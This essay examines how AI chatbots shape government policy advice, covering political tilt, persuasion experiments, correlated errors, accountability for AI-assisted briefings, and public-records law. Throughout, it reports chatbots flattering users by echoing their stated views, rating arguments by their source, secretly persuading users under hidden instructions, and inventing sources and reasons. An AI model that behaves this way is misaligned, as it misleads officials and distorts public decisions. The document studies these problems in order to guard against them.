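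Grok's small difference is misleading because Grok gave many liberal answers and also more conservative answers than any other model. It was the only model to lean conservative on war and the military, but it leaned liberal on criminal justice. An official working on defence and a colleague working on prisons could therefore get answers from Grok that lean in opposite directions, and a single overall score would not show either lean.

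Much of the tilt seems to come from decisions that developers make late in training. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three families of models before and after the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot. The models' answers to survey questions were mostly near the political centre before that stage, and close to those of Americans who call themselves strong Democrats after it. A developer could presumably shift the answers again with the next update, so the tilt could change even if an official keeps using the same tool.

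The choice of model might also matter if public bodies let AI agents bargain on their behalf. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, ran 5,947 simulated discussions in which agents representing invented people divided up a budget. Of the five models tested, agents built on Claude Opus 5 moved the result closest to what their person wanted, and agents built on Mistral Large had the least influence. Agents instructed to write more or cooperate less also gained influence. The budgets were not real, but two departments negotiating this way would have reason to care which model the other side was using.

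### Naming a minister or a source

Officials also influence the answer through what they put in the prompt. Several guides and training courses encourage them to add context, such as which minister will read the note. AlgorithmWatch ran small tests of how such context affects the answer.

In one test, a policy analyst asks a chatbot to reply to two emails about AI regulation before a hearing in the German parliament. One email comes from the office of Saskia Esken of the centre-left SPD, and the other from the office of Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU. Both offices ask what the evidence most strongly supports. The reply to Esken's office favoured strong regulation and the reply to Merz's office favoured caution about sweeping regulation, both with medium confidence.

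AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the emails also expressed different opinions. Esken's office wrote that it supported strong regulation, while Merz's office worried about the burden on companies, and the prompt asked for replies that were as helpful as possible to each recipient. The chatbot may have been responding only to the opinions. If so, this is the same behaviour, called sycophancy, that Pradhan and colleagues measured in GPT, Ministral and Qwen.

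In a ministry the distinction may not matter much, because officials usually know who the minister is and what the minister thinks. An official who tells the chatbot the minister's view to make a note more useful may get that view back as a finding about the evidence. The minister then reads it as support from someone who looked into the question. Asking for "evidence-based" advice is not enough to prevent this, since both emails asked for it.

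Another test used an argument that Switzerland should reconsider nuclear power. The chatbot rated the argument's strength at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to an economic institute at the university ETH Zurich, but at 0.58 when the prompt attributed the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. In its explanation, the chatbot described the foundation's supposed support for nuclear power as "highly implausible".

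Many people would instead give an argument extra weight because it had convinced an opponent. If a farmers' union supported the ten-metre pesticide rule, the minister would surely want to know. A chatbot that treated the union's support as suspicious might discount the most telling evidence in the file.

These tests can't establish how often this happens. AlgorithmWatch reports that similar changes to a prompt sometimes had no such effect, and that the chatbot sometimes recognised that it was being asked to support an assumption. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026), by Michele Loi, who worked on the tests, describes 26 runs of the tests involving sources, using Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. In eight runs the ratings did not change. In another, the rating rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when an argument for looser budgets was attributed to Christian Lindner, a politician known for strict ones.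 Most runs also presented all the sources one after another in a single conversation, so earlier ratings could affect later ones.

Loi then ran a larger study, with a plan published in advance and a separate request for each rating, which produced 2,976 usable ratings of six short texts. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average of 0.36 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when it was attributed to the College Republicans. A civil-rights argument got 0.74 and 0.72 from the same two sources. A general dislike of CODEPINK would have lowered both of its scores, so the gap must depend on the combination of source and argument. Claude models showed gaps of this kind on German and Swiss topics, while GPT-4o showed very little. Loi thinks the clearest cases are explained by how well an argument fits the views expected of its source, but the study did not isolate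 that cause.

One remedy is to remove the names before asking a chatbot to assess an argument. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models agreed strongly about the same texts when the prompt didn't name a source. But a claim's source can be evidence, especially when the reader can't check the claim. Loi would keep the source and assess separately whether the group really said something and how good its reasoning is, so that doubts about the first don't lower the score for the second. An official could do this by using a separate prompt for each question.

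### Whether people follow a tilt

A slanted answer has no effect if the official ignores it, but some policymakers say AI does influence them. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that 27% of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff surveyed said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. However, people are poor judges of what has influenced them, so experiments are better evidence.

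Aldahoul and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,523 Americans. Participants supported or opposed proposals on gun control, immigration, the police and taxes, in most cases after a three-minute conversation with a chatbot. The researchers had measured beforehand which way each model leaned on each topic. In some conversations they instructed the model to argue for that side, and in others they told it only to stay on topic. The instruction to argue moved people 10.6 percentage points further towards the model's side. Without it, the estimated effect was −0.2 points, and the researchers could rule out the smallest effect they had decided in advance would matter.

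This null result matters because most officials presumably use chatbots that nobody has told to argue for a side. It suggests that a model can have a measurable tilt without passing it on in a short conversation. But these conversations were very short, and in 391 cases the participant typed nothing before the time ran out.

For a longer experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary. Another group used an ordinary version and then had a single conversation in which the chatbot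 openly argued against their view. That conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that in a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the secret persuasion would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The hidden campaign failed partly because the chatbot rarely brought up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered the subject. A policy official, by contrast, opens the chatbot because of the contested subject. A smaller test within the same project is closer to that situation. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present it favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three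 weeks later.

Together, these experiments suggest that hidden instructions are more dangerous than a model's ordinary bias. Government chatbots such as Queensland's QChat can carry instructions that the user never sees. An instruction to make answers fit government policy could work like an instruction to argue for a side, even if whoever wrote it wanted only consistency.

An experiment by Fisher and colleagues, summarised in *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), also used deliberately biased models, but it looked at decisions about public money, which are closer to what officials do. People who used a biased model shifted their division of public resources in the direction of the bias, whatever their own party and mostly without being aware of it.

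Knowing about a bias may offer some protection. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about economic beliefs that most economists reject. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people were first warned that it was biased. But Pradhan and colleagues cite a study of sycophantic chatbots in which warnings changed what users thought of the system without reliably reducing its influence. A ministry that puts its own crest on a chatbot may be suggesting that the chatbot's answers can be trusted.

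### From volunteers to ministries

Nearly all these participants were members of the public giving opinions they would never have to defend. An official usually knows more about the subject, has colleagues who may object, and could face a parliamentary committee. These differences should make officials harder to influence than the participants were.

But a chatbot can change advice without changing an official's opinion, because the official can copy its text into a document. An official with no view about whether costs should come first may still paste in a paragraph that puts them first. ChatGPT's sentences ended up in a letter from Bellingham's mayor to the state without anyone having to persuade her of anything. The experiments measured what people thought after a conversation, and a similar test of the mayor's opinions would have found no effect.

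The experiments also tested support for a proposal that was already under consideration. In the pesticide example, the minister never saw the plain ten-metre rule, and a survey about the three options offered would not have revealed that it was missing. A better experiment would have officials write briefings on the same subject with different models or no model, then compare which options the final briefings included.

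*Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* is the registered plan for a trial involving real policymaking in Sri Lanka, which runs from September 2026 to September 2027. Participants working on economic policy will get a tool that searches and summarises a library of research, with links to the sources. The trial won't settle whether a chatbot's answers change advice, because its main outcomes are participants' attitudes to evidence, their views of AI tools and their self-reported use of research, rather than changes in their recommendations.

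### A small shift in many briefings

If staff use a chatbot for a share *a* of all briefings, and it shifts the recommendations in those briefings by *d* percentage points, the overall shift across all briefings is *a* × *d*. For example, if staff use it for 40% of briefings and it shifts those recommendations by 10 points, the overall shift is 4 points.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 briefings, each one recommends for or against a stricter rule. Officials write 400 of them with the chatbot, which makes a recommendation for the stricter rule 10 percentage points more likely. That adds 40 such recommendations, or 4% of the total. Nobody could tell from reading one briefing whether it was among the 40, so finding a tilt requires comparing many exchanges.

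The answer depends heavily on *d*, and nobody knows what *d* is for ordinary chatbot use. Aldahoul and colleagues found a value of about ten points when they instructed a model to argue for a side, and −0.2 points when they did not. The second value would make the total shift less than a tenth of a point. Neither number applies directly to briefings, but they show how much the result could vary.

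Chatbots can also have considerable influence without changing the total number of recommendations for the stricter rule. If half the 400 briefings came from a tool that leaned toward that rule and half from a tool that leaned equally against it, the first group would have 20 extra recommendations for it and the second would have 20 fewer. Models that amplify the user's view would be even harder to detect from the total, because they would push officials on both sides further in the direction they already leaned.

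### Agreement that isn't independent

Ministers and senior officials often rely on several people having reached the same conclusion. This works because individual mistakes tend to cancel out, but only if the people make different mistakes.

Suppose *n* advisers each estimate something, such as the cost of a policy, and the errors of each have a variance of *s*². (Variance measures how widely the errors spread.) Let *r* be the correlation between any two advisers' errors, where 0 means that one adviser's error tells you nothing about another's and 1 means that they always err together. The variance of their average error is:

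*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

The formula comes from adding *n* terms of *s*², one for each adviser, to *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rs*², one for each adviser paired with each of the others, and dividing the sum by *n*².

With 100 advisers and no correlation, the variance of the average error is 0.01*s*². With a correlation of 0.3 it is 0.307*s*², about thirty times as large and roughly the same as for three independent advisers. Adding more advisers would hardly help, because the part of the variance that comes from *r* does not shrink as *n* grows, and the total cannot fall below 0.3*s*².

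The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have measured the correlation among officials who share a chatbot. Their estimates would be correlated even without AI, because officials in one department read the same papers and learn from the same managers. If that correlation was already 0.1 and a shared chatbot raised it to 0.3, 100 officials would be equivalent to about three independent advisers instead of about nine. Averaging their estimates would also not remove a bias that shifted every estimate by the same amount.

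Letting each official choose a tool may not protect against this, because many of them choose the same few. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), which draws on a survey in several countries, reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini dominate use in the public sector, mostly because individuals have adopted them. Tools with different names can also run on the same model. AlgorithmWatch notes that Redbox, a chatbot built for British civil servants, ran on models from outside companies. At its peak it had more than 6,000 users and handled 30,000 messages a week.

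Even models from different companies may share the same gaps. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models the texts of 15 Romanian legislative proposals, asked them to write the official reasons for each, and compared the results with the real explanatory documents. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 all scored between 4.63 and 4.64 out of 5 for closeness to the real documents. All six models did well on routine proposals, such as those putting EU law into effect, but invented plausible, unfounded reasons for politically unusual ones. Lucau and Voicu conclude that ignorance of local context is a bigger risk than a stable political lean. Another model did the scoring, and similar scores don't prove that the models made the same mistakes. But an official who checked one chatbot's explanation of an unusual bill against another's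 might just get another set of invented reasons.

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews broader evidence, from research on language, perspectives and reasoning, that shared models make people's work more alike. Language models favour likely continuations, so common phrasings and mainstream opinions tend to displace rarer ones. Studies in the review found that college essays written by AI varied less than those written by people, and that writing on Reddit and in scientific papers has become less varied in style. The evidence is much stronger for style than for conclusions, and two officials who write in the same bland style can still recommend different things. None of the examples is a government briefing.

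A manager can mistake dependent advice for independent advice. Suppose three officials each send a note recommending the voluntary code for pesticides. Even if they all relied on the same chatbot, their notes may differ in wording and perhaps in sources, because each official asked the question slightly differently and edited the answer. Suppose also that an official working alone picks the better of two options 70% of the time, and that the manager has no other reason to prefer either. If three officials work independently and agree, the chance that they are right is about 93% (0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³)). If all three have passed on the answer of one chatbot that is right 70% of the time, the chance is still 70%. The manager can't tell which is the case unless the officials explain in their notes how they reached the recommendation.

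Departments also have habitual ways of phrasing questions. AlgorithmWatch points out that if officials all prompt chatbots similarly, institutional assumptions can shape the questions and then reappear in the answers, where they look like consensus. For example, a department that always asks what a rule will cost businesses may receive a hundred notes that all treat costs as important.

### How AI could make advice better

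Officials would not necessarily give better advice without chatbots. The official in Page's study who turned to a colleague's uncle might have learned a lot from a chatbot. A decision based on a single briefing also benefits when that briefing becomes more accurate, however closely its errors match those in other briefings. AI can lower each adviser's error variance (*s*²) while raising the correlation between advisers' errors (*r*). If *r* rose from 0.1 to 0.3 among 100 advisers, their average would still improve as long as *s*² fell by more than about 64%. That is a demanding condition, but any reduction in *s*² helps when a decision relies on one adviser.

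AI may also correct mistakes that people share. *How Ensembling AI and Public Managers Improves Decision-Making* compares how public managers and an AI assessed 2,000 real job candidates, and reports that combining the two may reduce ethnic bias. Hiring is not policy advice, but simple statistics suggest why combining judgements might help in both. If a person and a model are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of their two judgements has 35% less variance than either alone. This benefit depends on the two judging separately. Officials can keep their judgement separate by writing it down before they ask the chatbot, but if they ask first, they may adopt its answer as their own.

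The Institute for Government, a British think tank, argues that language models could also make ministers better informed and so better able to challenge their officials. But it worries that ministers could become attached to superficial talking points, which they can now get instantly on any subject, and that this would make it harder to give them good advice.

Officials can probably get a wider range of evidence from the tools they already have by asking differently. All six models that Pradhan and colleagues tested could argue either side of a question at nearly full strength, and their own positions barely showed. The pesticide adviser, who asked for three options and got three, could have asked for the strongest case for the present rule, then for the plain ten-metre rule, and then for each alternative. That would have taken a few more minutes. It would have helped only if the adviser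 had thought of the plain ten-metre rule, but that was the ministry's own proposal.

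## Who answers for advice that AI helped to write

Most governments say that officials who use AI remain responsible for what they do with its output. In its *AI Playbook*, the UK Government (2025) tells civil servants that being accountable as a user means "you take responsibility for a system's outputs and its potential consequences". The Scottish Government tells staff that using AI "does not reduce your responsibility" for the decisions their service makes. AlgorithmWatch quotes a similar requirement from Switzerland's Competence Network for Artificial Intelligence, under which officials "must be able to justify at all times any decisions" they base on generative AI. Germany's federal guidelines put less emphasis on the individual official. In AlgorithmWatch's translation, they call for "traceable results" and "human oversight", and they leave each authority to decide which steps of its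 work can involve AI "without jeopardising traceability".

The British rule makes users responsible, but shortly afterwards the government adds that responsibility for any output or decision that AI supports "always rests with the public organisation". Both statements can be true, as a hospital and a surgeon can both answer for the same operation. But a committee investigating the pesticide rule could use the first statement to blame the analyst and the second to blame the ministry.

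AlgorithmWatch objects that such documents require officials to oversee AI without explaining how. The UK requirement for "meaningful human control at the right stages", for example, depends on a reviewer being able to identify what the AI contributed. A manager who skims a draft and approves it technically keeps a "human in the loop". Even a careful fact-checker can miss that an accurate answer is skewed. AlgorithmWatch found the same vagueness in documents from the European Commission, the EU's Court of Justice and the European Data Protection Supervisor.

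Guidance for a whole government can't list the right checks for every task, so it has to be somewhat vague. When the stakes are high, the UK Government also requires organisations to make sure that reviewers can spot risks and step in, and to reconsider using AI at all if the risks are too great. But these requirements apply only if somebody recognises the task as high-risk, and nobody in the pesticide example would have seen a half-page summary that way.

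### The case for holding the user responsible

Departments can enforce the rule through the managers, codes of conduct and disciplinary procedures they already have. Because the duty belongs to the person rather than the software, the rule does not need rewriting when a vendor releases a new model.

Holding officials responsible for advice they write with AI also keeps a human answerable. A parliamentary committee can't question or penalise a chatbot, so if officials could blame the tool, the committee couldn't take its questions any further. The user is usually the only person who has seen both the prompt and the answer, so they are best placed to catch a mistake. Officials who know they will have to answer for a text have a reason to read it properly.

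Officials have always relied on sources they did not write, such as consultants' reports, submissions from lobby groups and drafts by junior colleagues. An official who passes on a consultant's wrong figure is still accountable for it. On this view, a chatbot is one more source, and a professional should know how far to trust it.

This last argument is good but not conclusive. Unlike a chatbot, a consultant has a reputation to lose and can explain the method two years later. Officials also know roughly which way a farmers' union leans, but often can't tell which way a chatbot does. And trust in a chatbot may grow faster than it should. Apolitical describes an "accuracy paradox", in which users check a system less as it makes fewer errors, so the remaining errors are more likely to get through. The rule may therefore depend on vigilance that declines as the tools improve.

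### Four conditions for a fair rule

It seems fair to hold someone responsible for a fault in AI-assisted advice if that person knew AI had helped, could have detected the fault, had time to look for it, and can later show what they did. The first three conditions concern whether the person deserves blame, and the fourth concerns whether anyone will be able to tell.

The pesticide advice wrongly omitted the eight studies, the caveat about a single region and the ten-metre rule. The conditions apply differently to each person who handled the advice.

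| Person and fault | Knew about the AI | Could detect the fault | Had time | Can show what happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst, missing studies | Yes | Yes, by reading them | No | Mostly, if the ministry kept its log |
| Manager, missing studies | No | Only by asking the analyst | Yes | Partly, from the note as it arrived |
| Manager, missing caveat | Yes | Yes, by comparing the two versions | Yes | Yes, from the two versions |
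| Adviser, missing ten-metre rule | Yes | Yes, it was the ministry's own proposal | Probably | No, the conversation is gone |
| Minister, missing ten-metre rule | No | Could notice the gap but not the reason | Perhaps | Only what the submission contained |

All four conditions hold only in the case of the manager and the missing caveat, and the missing caveat probably did less damage than the missing option. In every other case, the rule of personal responsibility is either somewhat unfair or hard to enforce.

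The analyst's two eight-hour days allowed 80 minutes for each of the twelve studies, with no time left to write the note. Whoever set that deadline had in effect decided that the analyst would not read everything. Lack of time excuses the analyst for not checking every study, but not for failing to disclose this, because the analyst needed only one sentence to say that the summary relied mainly on four of them.

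The adviser fails the fourth condition, but this should not be an excuse, because they chose to use the unapproved app. If missing evidence protected people, officials would have a good reason to prefer tools that leave none.

In Britain the manager would also have had a problem because the UK Government bars staff from putting official information into public chatbots unless it is already published or cleared for publication. An inquiry could easily discipline the manager for pasting the note into a public chatbot and never notice that the caveat had been lost.

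### School closures in Tromsø

The conditions fail in similar ways in real cases. On 18 February 2025 the chief executive of Tromsø, a municipality in northern Norway, opened a consultation on reorganising its schools and kindergartens. The background report's chapter on research into school size and quality cited some studies that did not exist. The municipality hired PwC to find out why. *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (PwC, 2025) lists seven invented sources and explains how they got into the report.

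A working group of three led the project and did most of the writing. The wider project group had encouraged the use of AI to reduce the workload, and staff mainly used ChatGPT from private accounts. Someone asked it to summarise an existing text on school size and then asked it for sources. This reversed the normal order of research, because the text was written before the sources were found. ChatGPT supplied authors, titles and publishers that looked plausible.

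Each author was responsible for checking their own text. Somebody asked in a comment on the working draft whether AI had generated the sources. The group had begun to check the reference list but never finished. PwC blames the lack of follow-up partly on the absence of a single person in charge of quality. Senior managers received the documents on a Friday, before a presentation to the heads of schools and other units the following Monday. They complained that they had too little time, and PwC doubted that a review at their level could find such errors anyway.

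Staff at the University of Tromsø were preparing the teacher-training programme's response to the consultation when they checked the references and found that several were wrong. The municipality heard about the errors on 27 March, stopped the consultation and withdrew the proposal. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the chief executive, Stig Tore Johnsen, publicly accepted responsibility, although there is no indication that he had used the AI himself.

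Tromsø is good evidence for a rival view, that the institution should answer because it sets the deadlines, chooses the tools and provides the training. In September 2024, partway through the project, the municipality adopted an AI policy instructing staff to check AI text and to label any that nobody had reviewed. But the policy did not specify which tools they could use, and the municipality gave no training and announced the policy on the intranet without explaining its contents. The project's risk assessment covered 21 risks, including local opposition and unrest among staff, but not AI. The deadline moved forward by two days near the end. Any of the three authors might have made the same mistake under these conditions, and disciplining one of them would not have changed those conditions.

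PwC also concluded that AI had not affected the proposal, because the council had decided in 2021 that it wanted fewer and larger schools. This is plausible for the proposal's general direction, but the same evaluation found it unclear what had been decisive for the proposed structure and how its authors had weighed the council's principles against each other. It is therefore hard to be confident that the AI-assisted research summary was not decisive. PwC relied on interviews and on documents that others supplied, without verifying them independently.

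PwC recommended that someone genuinely review the text and references of such documents before consultation, and that the municipality define who does this and ban private accounts on free chatbots. The schools question was still open more than a year later, in April 2026, when Tromsø municipality (2026) advertised a contract for a new knowledge base on its nurseries and schools.

### Suspended officials in South Africa

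South Africa's government reacted to a similar failure by suspending people. On 10 April 2026 it published a draft national AI policy that the Cabinet had approved. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* gives the sequence of events. On 24 April an organisation called Article One wrote to the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems in the draft. On 25 April News24, a news site, reported that at least six of the draft's 67 references were fictitious, and Malatsi withdrew the policy on 26 April. He later told a parliamentary committee that the department had learned of the invented references from the media, iAfrica reports.

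Two officials acknowledged the undisclosed use of ChatGPT in editing the document. The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, traced the references to a document from Chile that officials had translated from Spanish, but would not confirm that the false ones had come from there. If they had, the officials may have copied them rather than asked a chatbot for them. In that case, a note disclosing that ChatGPT was used for editing would have been true, but would have given readers no particular reason to check the references.

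Several layers of review had also failed. According to ITWeb, Malatsi admitted to the committee that "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference". Checking all 67 references would have required no knowledge of AI and, at five minutes each, would have taken under six hours. Lack of time was therefore a much weaker excuse here than for the pesticide analyst.

When Malatsi withdrew the draft, he promised "consequence management for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance" (Nozulela, 2026, *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources*). By late May the department had suspended the two officials as a precaution, stressing that this was not a finding of guilt, and expected disciplinary hearings within weeks. Committee members worried that the two might be scapegoats for poor oversight. Malatsi conceded that there was "both a systems challenge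 and equally a people challenge". The department promised rules on disclosing and checking AI use, and appointed seven unpaid outside experts to review the next draft, which it planned to publish for comment in January 2027.

South Africa's home affairs department responded in much the same way to invented references in a Cabinet-approved white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees. Legalbrief's *Officials suspended over AI hallucinations in policy paper* (2026) reports that News24 again found the references, and that the department moved to suspend a chief director and another director. iAfrica reports that the department also promised to review every policy document from the past three and a half years, roughly the time since ChatGPT's release.

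### The moral crumple zone

The committee's worry about scapegoats resembles an idea from the anthropologist Madeleine Elish. She argues that the nearest human in a highly automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver, this person absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude suddenly had to take over, yet they received much of the blame.

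The idea fits the pesticide analyst's case quite well. If a ministry gives an analyst two days to summarise twelve studies with a chatbot, then points to a rule that users must check everything, it has set the analyst up to take the blame for anything the summary leaves out.

It fits the South African officials less well. Unlike a pilot taking over a falling aircraft, they apparently had weeks rather than seconds, and someone editing a document can decline to use a chatbot, disclose its use, or look up a reference. But the department told the committee that it would formalise its expectations about disclosure, which suggests that the officials had no formal duty to disclose AI use when they edited the document. They may deserve blame for the unverified references, which were never acceptable, and less for not mentioning ChatGPT. The Cabinet and the ministry also let the document through but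 were not suspended.

Blaming the institution has the opposite weakness, because it can leave no person answerable. PwC deliberately examined Tromsø's organisation rather than the conduct of individuals. Its evaluation does not identify who asked ChatGPT for sources, who wrote the suspicious comment or who should have acted on it. Thompson made a similar criticism of the official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001. Johnsen, the chief executive, accepted responsibility for the whole affair, but that did not by itself explain any particular part of it.

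In Tromsø, where nobody was looking for culprits, staff described the unfinished check and the private accounts, and the municipality could learn from both. In South Africa, the department told parliament less than the committee wanted to know, partly because it had a duty to treat the two officials fairly. A disciplinary process can therefore delay the explanation a committee needs. It might help to establish how a document went wrong before deciding on penalties, though staff may speak less freely if they expect penalties.

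### Why invented sources get caught

Outsiders exposed the false references in all three cases, after the documents had passed through internal review. Anyone can look for a book and find that it doesn't exist, so they did not need a log or a freedom of information request.

The same is true when a contractor writes the document. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) reports that a health-care report for a Canadian province cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. Týden's *Ve zprávě k australskému zákazu sítí pro děti jsou vymyšlené citace* (2026) summarises an analysis by *The Guardian*, which found errors in six citations in one part of the report on an Australian government trial of age-checking technology. The British organisation that ran the trial first denied using AI, then said it had used ChatGPT to rework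 and shorten some paragraphs, but still denies that ChatGPT produced any citations. A government that buys such a report may fail even the first condition, because it depends on the contractor to disclose that it used AI.

Known cases of AI errors in policy documents are therefore a skewed sample, because most are faults that an outsider can prove from the published text. Slanted answers are harder to detect, as was the omission of eight studies from the pesticide note. If newer models invent fewer sources, outsiders may lose one of the few signs that an official relied too heavily on a chatbot, while the answers remain slanted.

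This also limits what governments can learn from these scandals. Checking every reference takes little effort and is worth doing, but it would not have restored the plain ten-metre rule. That would have required someone to ask which options the ministry had considered and who had removed some of them.

### Dividing the duties

Personal and institutional responsibility are compatible if each person answers for the part they control. For advice like the pesticide note, the duties might fall on four people:

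- The author tells the next reader what AI contributed, checks the text they keep, and states what they did not check.
- The manager allows time for the checking, asks how the author reached the recommendation, and compares any shortened version with the original.
- The tool owner, who runs the chatbot for the department, answers for its hidden instructions, its testing and its logs, and warns staff about known faults.
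- The senior official decides which tools staff may use, what training they receive and which documents need a second check, and explains any failure of these arrangements to ministers and parliament.

The UK Government already recommends part of this, including a "chain of human responsibility" from the developers of a model to its end-users, and a senior responsible owner for the use of AI in each project. But the people it lists in that chain do not include a manager who only receives a text. A briefing note is also not an AI project, so the pesticide advice would probably have had no senior responsible owner. A department would do better to apply all the duties to important documents, but not to every email, whether or not anyone has admitted to using AI.

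Dividing responsibility among four people could bring back the problem of many hands, in which each person blames the next. Tromsø had named a steering group, a project owner and a project group, but had not made clear what these roles involved. The working group wanted more direction from its leaders, while the leaders thought they were not supposed to manage the details. Job titles did not help, because nobody had written down who would check the references and by when.

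If the duties were written down, the committee could ask more precise questions about the pesticide rule. The analyst would have to explain why the note did not mention the eight studies, and the manager would have to explain why nobody had compared the half-page with the original. Whoever set the two-day deadline would have to defend it. The adviser would answer for the missing option and the lost conversation. No tool owner could answer for the app used on the train, because nobody in the ministry ran it. But if the ministry gave its advisers no approved tool that worked on a phone, the committee should ask the senior official why.

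## When prompts and answers are official records

The adviser in the pesticide example deleted the conversation that had produced the minister's three options. Whether this broke a rule depends on whether the conversation was an official record, meaning information that a public body must legally keep as evidence of its work. Governments have issued guidance on this question since 2024, but the guidance differs from place to place, and courts have rarely addressed the question. As of September 2026, the media lawyer Steve Zansberg knew of no published American court decision on officials' chats with AI, according to his article *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition, 2026).

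### Creating, keeping and showing a record

The law can require a public body to create a record, keep it for a certain time, and show it to people who ask. An exchange with a chatbot can fall outside each duty for a different reason.

The US Federal Records Act requires agencies to "make and preserve records containing adequate and proper documentation" of their policies and decisions. An agency might do this with a memo explaining why it chose a rule, without keeping a transcript of every conversation behind the choice. A chatbot conversation may leave no transcript at all, because the user has switched off the chat history or, like the mayor of Bellingham, has not logged in.

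Even when a record of an exchange with AI exists, the agency may not have to keep it. Under the Washington Administrative Code's *Retention of records*, agencies in Washington State do not have to retain every record they created or used. Like most public bodies, they follow a retention schedule, which lists how long to keep each kind of record. Some kinds do not have to be kept at all, so staff can lawfully delete an exchange of that kind on the day they create it.

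A public body may keep an exchange and still refuse to release it, because access laws have exemptions for things like preliminary drafts. Conversely, an exchange that nobody had to keep can become public if it hasn't been deleted. MRSC, a nonprofit that advises local governments in Washington, explains in *Open the Pod Bay Doors* that an agency there must produce any record that exists when a request arrives, even if it could have destroyed the record earlier.

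### The US federal tests

The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* is the most detailed official explanation of when prompts and answers are records. The National Archives sent it to federal records officers on 21 August 2026. It states that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record, and that agencies have to look at what happened to the material afterwards.

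The Act has two requirements. The agency must have made or received the information under federal law or in the course of public business. It must also have preserved the information, or the information must be "appropriate for preservation", as evidence of what the agency does or because the content is valuable. The National Archives explains how each term applies to AI:

- **Made** means that employees or contractors created the information as part of their official duties, which would normally include typing a prompt for work.
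- **Received** means that staff accepted or collected it. An agency has not necessarily received an answer that merely sits on the servers of ChatGPT or Claude. It has done so once someone downloads the answer or otherwise captures it in an agency system and uses it officially.
- **Preserved** means filed or stored. For example, an agency may require staff who use AI to search for documents under the Freedom of Information Act to file their prompts, in case they later have to describe the search in a sworn declaration.
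- **Appropriate for preservation** means that the agency ought to keep the information, whether or not its own policies mention it.

The National Archives then lists circumstances that point towards a record. The agency used the material in official business, relied on it in a decision, circulated it, built it into its systems, controlled it, or needs it for business or legal reasons. There is no score to add up, and each agency has the main responsibility for deciding. The examples are more concrete:

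| Material | Likely a federal record if | Likely not a record if |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Staff save it in an agency system and circulate it or use it officially | It serves only the user's convenience |
| Answer | Staff save it in an agency system and use it for official business | Nobody acts on it |
| Meeting summary | It goes to colleagues or serves as the official account | It only helps the user remember |
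| Audit trail (a log) | The agency captures it and uses it, for instance in an investigation | The system merely retains it |
| AI software | The agency created it or significantly modified it | It is an ordinary commercial product |

In one of the memo's scenarios, an employee asks a chatbot some early questions for a white paper and switches on the audit trail in case she needs to look back. She then changes the paper's focus and never shares the answers, uses them or saves them in an agency system. The answers are probably not records, which seems sensible, since few people would want the government to archive every abandoned line of research.

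But the rule on unused results works badly when the complaint is that something was left out. Suppose the pesticide adviser's chatbot had offered five options, including the plain ten-metre rule, and the adviser had forwarded only three. The agency could dispose of the other two as unused results without an approved schedule, even though those were the options the parliamentary committee wanted to see.

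The memo's other scenario concerns audit trails. An agency logs everything its employees do on its AI platform, and the security department copies one person's log to investigate possible misuse. That copy becomes a federal record, but the rest of the log does not become one merely because the system retains it, even if it contains every prompt behind a major regulation. An inquiry into the regulation would presumably give the agency a reason to keep those prompts, but the software might delete them before the inquiry begins.

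Exchanges that qualify as records may not be kept for long. A "transitory" record is needed for less than 180 days and not for any financial or legal obligation, and staff can destroy it when they no longer need it. An "intermediary" record is used to create a later record, and staff can destroy it once the later one exists. Other records follow the retention schedule for what the AI helped produce, such as an email or a final report, because "the fact that AI was used is secondary".

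If the pesticide analyst had worked for a US agency, the exchange that summarised the twelve studies could well have been an intermediary record, which the analyst could have deleted as soon as the note was finished. The note would then have been the only evidence of how the chatbot had summarised the studies. The National Archives also says agencies' policies must document how the agencies form basic policies and "make possible a proper scrutiny by the Congress". An agency that took this seriously could keep the exchanges behind an important rule for much longer, but the memo leaves that choice to the agency.

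### Whether the exclusion covers chats with ChatGPT

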